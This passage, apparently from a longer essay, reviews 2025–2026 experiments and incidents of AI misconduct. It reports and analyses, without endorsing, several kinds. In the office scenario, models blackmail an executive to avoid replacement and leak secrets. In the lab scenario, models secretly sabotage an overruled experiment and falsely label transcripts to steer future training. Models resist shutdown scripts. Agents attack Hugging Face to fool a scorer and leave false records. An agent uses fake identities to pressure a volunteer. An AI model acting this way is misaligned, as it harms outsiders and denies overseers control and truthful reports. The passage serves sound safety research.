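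If Pope is right, the models that understood customers' interests and got detailed feedback should mostly go on helping. If evolution is the better guide, most models in all four groups should pursue approval, or something stranger that coincided with it in training. The researchers should also write down beforehand which aim they expect in each group. If 95 of the 100 models in a group had the predicted aim, training would predict aims quite well, at least on this scale. If the models in a group had a dozen different aims, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that knowing how developers trained a system tells us little about its aims. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether aims become easier or harder to predict as models become more capable.

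## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 do when their aims conflict with ours

Training small models from scratch would show how aims form, but we can already see what finished models do when their goal or task conflicts with what people want. Developers and outside testers have staged many such conflicts. In an unscripted case in July 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems while trying to pass a test.

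### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played an email agent called Alex at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was turning away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle would replace it later that day with a system that shared the company's new aims, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4o did so in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

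The researchers then removed one pressure at a time. In one variant, Alex had no special goal and its replacement had the same priorities. In another, the company promised to keep Alex, but someone claiming to represent a rival firm that shared Alex's goal asked Alex for confidential blueprints. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of five models took the harmful action.

| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a replacement | Blackmail, with only a replacement | Leak, with only a goal conflict |
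|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4.1 stopped resisting when its replacement would serve the same ends, which fits Bostrom's account of survival as an instrumental goal. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed Kyle even when its replacement had the same priorities. This is not clear evidence that it valued survival for its own sake, because the models' written reasoning in this variant was mixed. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, or assumed that the company would suffer from losing an agent that had served it well. Anthropic suspects that several of these causes contributed.

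When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, in a single run. This is good evidence that the models did not harm people unprompted. Instructions reduced the harmful behavior but did not stop it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, among other rules, cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and a rule against disclosing confidential information cut its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

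The main criticism is that the scenario was built to produce blackmail. Anthropic's researchers kept rewriting the emails to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and the emails implied that honest appeals would fail. So the 96% figure doesn't measure how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail someone. Blackmail is also an obvious next event in a story with an affair, a deadline and an executive the model can email, and a model trained on many thrillers might produce it for that reason.

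Models may also recognise a test and behave better. In a further 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It said the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and committed blackmail in 55.1% of those. In most runs it said it was in a test, and it committed blackmail in 6.5% of those. Anthropic takes this as a hint that tests may understate the problem. But the researchers did not control what the model concluded, so the gap may not measure the effect of believing the scenario is real. A model already inclined towards blackmail might be more likely to call it real.

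Anthropic says it has since trained this fault out of its models. The Jerusalem Post reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has a perfect score on these evaluations, and that teaching principles together with examples worked better than examples alone. The company still treats the wider problem as unsolved. That seems right, because a perfect score on a well-known test could mean that the model has better aims or that it has learnt how to behave in that kind of test.

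### Sabotage and false labels in newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for other faults in newer models, covering 14 models from six developers. One scenario put an agent in charge of experiments at a fictional AI laboratory. The agent had objected that a planned experiment would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and its manager had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once. The other ten models tested in this scenario concealed nothing in 200 runs, although some often blocked or altered the experiment openly, in up to 13 of 20 runs.

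Open interference is much less dangerous, because a manager who knows about it can rerun the experiment. The 200 clean runs are encouraging, but there were only 20 for each model. A model that secretly sabotaged one experiment in ten would still have about a 12% chance of sabotaging none of its 20. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have failed a version developed on them.

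A second experiment is better evidence about motive. Models judged transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. They only had to say whether Sonnet had followed the order, and it plainly hadn't. When told that developers would train future models not to act like those labelled "non-compliant", Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label "compliant" in 85.6% of cases. When told instead that developers would train future models not to act like those labelled "compliant", it gave that label in 16.7% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

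The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the models' answers evidently depended on how the label would affect later models. This comes close to Bostrom's prediction that an agent will try to preserve its goals, except that the judge was protecting the values of future models as well as, or instead of, its own. Those values were decent, and as in the experiments on virtuous models, training for good character seems to have produced a model willing to overrule people to defend that character. Judges from other developers mislabelled between 1% and 14% of cases, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models care about, so the comparison between companies isn't fair. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's false labels to 6.7%, mainly because the model now declined to give a label. Declining is much better, because it lets the people running the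 system see that something is wrong.

Some models instead obeyed too readily. In another scenario, a founder who was closing his company wanted to keep his investors from learning about a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records for him in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. A few agents went too far in opposing the founder and sent his private information to the people he was cheating.

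### Switching a model off during a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues used a simpler test of whether models accept shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of easy problems, and partway through told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched it off. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models interfered with the script even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs. The rates varied widely between models and with the wording and position of the instruction.

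*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of these models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims that people tend to merge: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will do so unless developers intervene substantially, and that some future systems will do so even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiment supports the first claim. Supporting the third would require a reason to think that a model that ignores a shutdown script to finish some exercises would also do so when human survival was at stake.

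The models had also received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept being switched off, and they may just have given the first more weight. If so, they resemble Russell's coffee robot, and this reasoning would still be a serious fault in a machine with real power.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In those tests, researchers created the conflict through the situation they put the model in. Training can also change what a model does in nearly every situation. After GPT-4o learnt to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers have reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A single very small add-on to the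 network can be enough to cause it.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights gave no misaligned answers to a set of test questions before training on risky financial data, and gave them 40.7% of the time afterwards. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the pattern it showed when it was being honest roughly halved the rate, to between 20.8% and 24.2% depending on the method.

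In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage can also be uneven, with a model going badly wrong on some questions and hardly at all on others. The original model's internal response to a question helped to predict how badly the retrained model would answer it, so developers might be able to find some of the weak points before they train. They also tried several schedules that changed the pace of training, but found no strong case of a model that learnt the narrow lesson equally well with less damage elsewhere.

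A company can teach a model bad conduct by accident if its rewards favour cheating, even if it wants a useful product and would not choose bad examples on purpose the way the researchers did. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learnt to cheat on programming tasks used in the company's real training later tried to sabotage the code of a safety project in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread to other bad conduct, much as mentioning a security class had done for GPT-4o.

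These results partly support and partly undermine the hope that AI will be good by default. A few thousand bad examples can undo a model's good conduct, which suggests that its values are shallow. But good conduct probably spreads beyond the training examples in the same way bad conduct does, which would help explain why a modest amount of training on principles eliminated blackmail in tests that did not exactly match those examples.

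### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a difficult test of computer security skills called ExploitGym, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had to exploit a specified software weakness to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

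Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of their later work, including the attack, went into learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from this work.

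METR had an AI system classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack, and an agent could have several. Of the 100,

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it,
- 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts,
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials, and
- 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group.

The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer in about 60% of cases, and to find solutions or records in about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but even if many were wrong, there would be very little sign of a wish to dominate. The agents treated Hugging Face as a place where something useful might be stored. This supports Pinker and LeCun's view that capable machines need not want to rule. It equally supports Russell's reply that a machine can do serious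 harm without wanting to, because a task gives it reasons to gain access nobody meant it to have.

The agents' conduct only partly fits instrumental convergence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials that might help the "collective". Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of general resource-gathering. But several agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, to give other agents information. An agent that cared only about its own task would rarely do this. METR mentions that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have kept cooperating in a setting where it did harm.

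Most of the agents whose reasoning METR examined understood that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this seldom stopped them. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. OpenAI quotes other agents that refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, but the proposal failed because another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

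The agents mostly aimed their deceptions at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The ones METR found were small and obvious trials, but a technique for fooling a scorer would also mislead a person who read the same records.

Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, but many of the others may never have found it, so their absence is weak reassurance. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

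OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also says its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. The company designed that comparison itself after the incident, so outsiders should repeat it before anyone relies on the figure.

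OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong is more convincing, because much of it reflects badly on the company. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had also rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. If that works, it will support LeCun's expectation that engineers can correct bad objectives as they discover them, although in this case they discovered the problem after the agents had attacked another company.

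### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar but smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other models in none of their 44.

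In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete the challenge and that the deception was a by-product of its persistence. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

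About 92% of the runs went as AISI intended. The conditions were also unusually permissive, because AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. But that can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because an agent sometimes misbehaved even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence about how often models do this.

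AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were part of the simulation, it was wrong about its situation but may not have been willing to deceive a real person. The difference would have mattered little to the volunteer, but it matters a lot for prevention, because telling an agent clearly what is real would help if it was confused but not if it didn't care.

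### Reading motives from conduct

Most of the evidence about motives comes from what the models wrote while they were working, and Anthropic warns that such reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the behaviour. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to read them. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out, and found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

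A model might also play a role without having the motive behind it. The talk of a "swarm" and a "collective" could come straight from science fiction. Researchers can test for this by removing the dramatic details while keeping the incentives the same. A model that is playing a villain should stop when the story no longer calls for one, whereas a model that is pursuing a goal should carry on. The comparison between Anthropic's variants partly does this. Both blackmail scenarios included the same affair and the same deadline, and GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail only when its goal was at stake. But the goal conflict was also part of the story, so the result doesn't rule out role-play.

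Published rates of such conduct may be too high or too low. Testers look for situations in which models fail, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. But models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, which would lower the rates. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such conduct outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues describe a later case in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent wrote a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This shows that such conduct can happen outside experiments, but a single case is almost no help in estimating how often it does.

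It is even harder to infer what a superintelligence would do. Today's agents have little chance of taking control of anything important for long, so we can't tell from their failure to try whether they lack the motive or only the opportunity. Cheating on an impossible test also doesn't show that a system would seize a government. The agents at Hugging Face were skilled at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it was worth doing, and they spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. A more capable system might have realised that the task was broken and told someone, or it might have found a way to cheat without leaving a trace.
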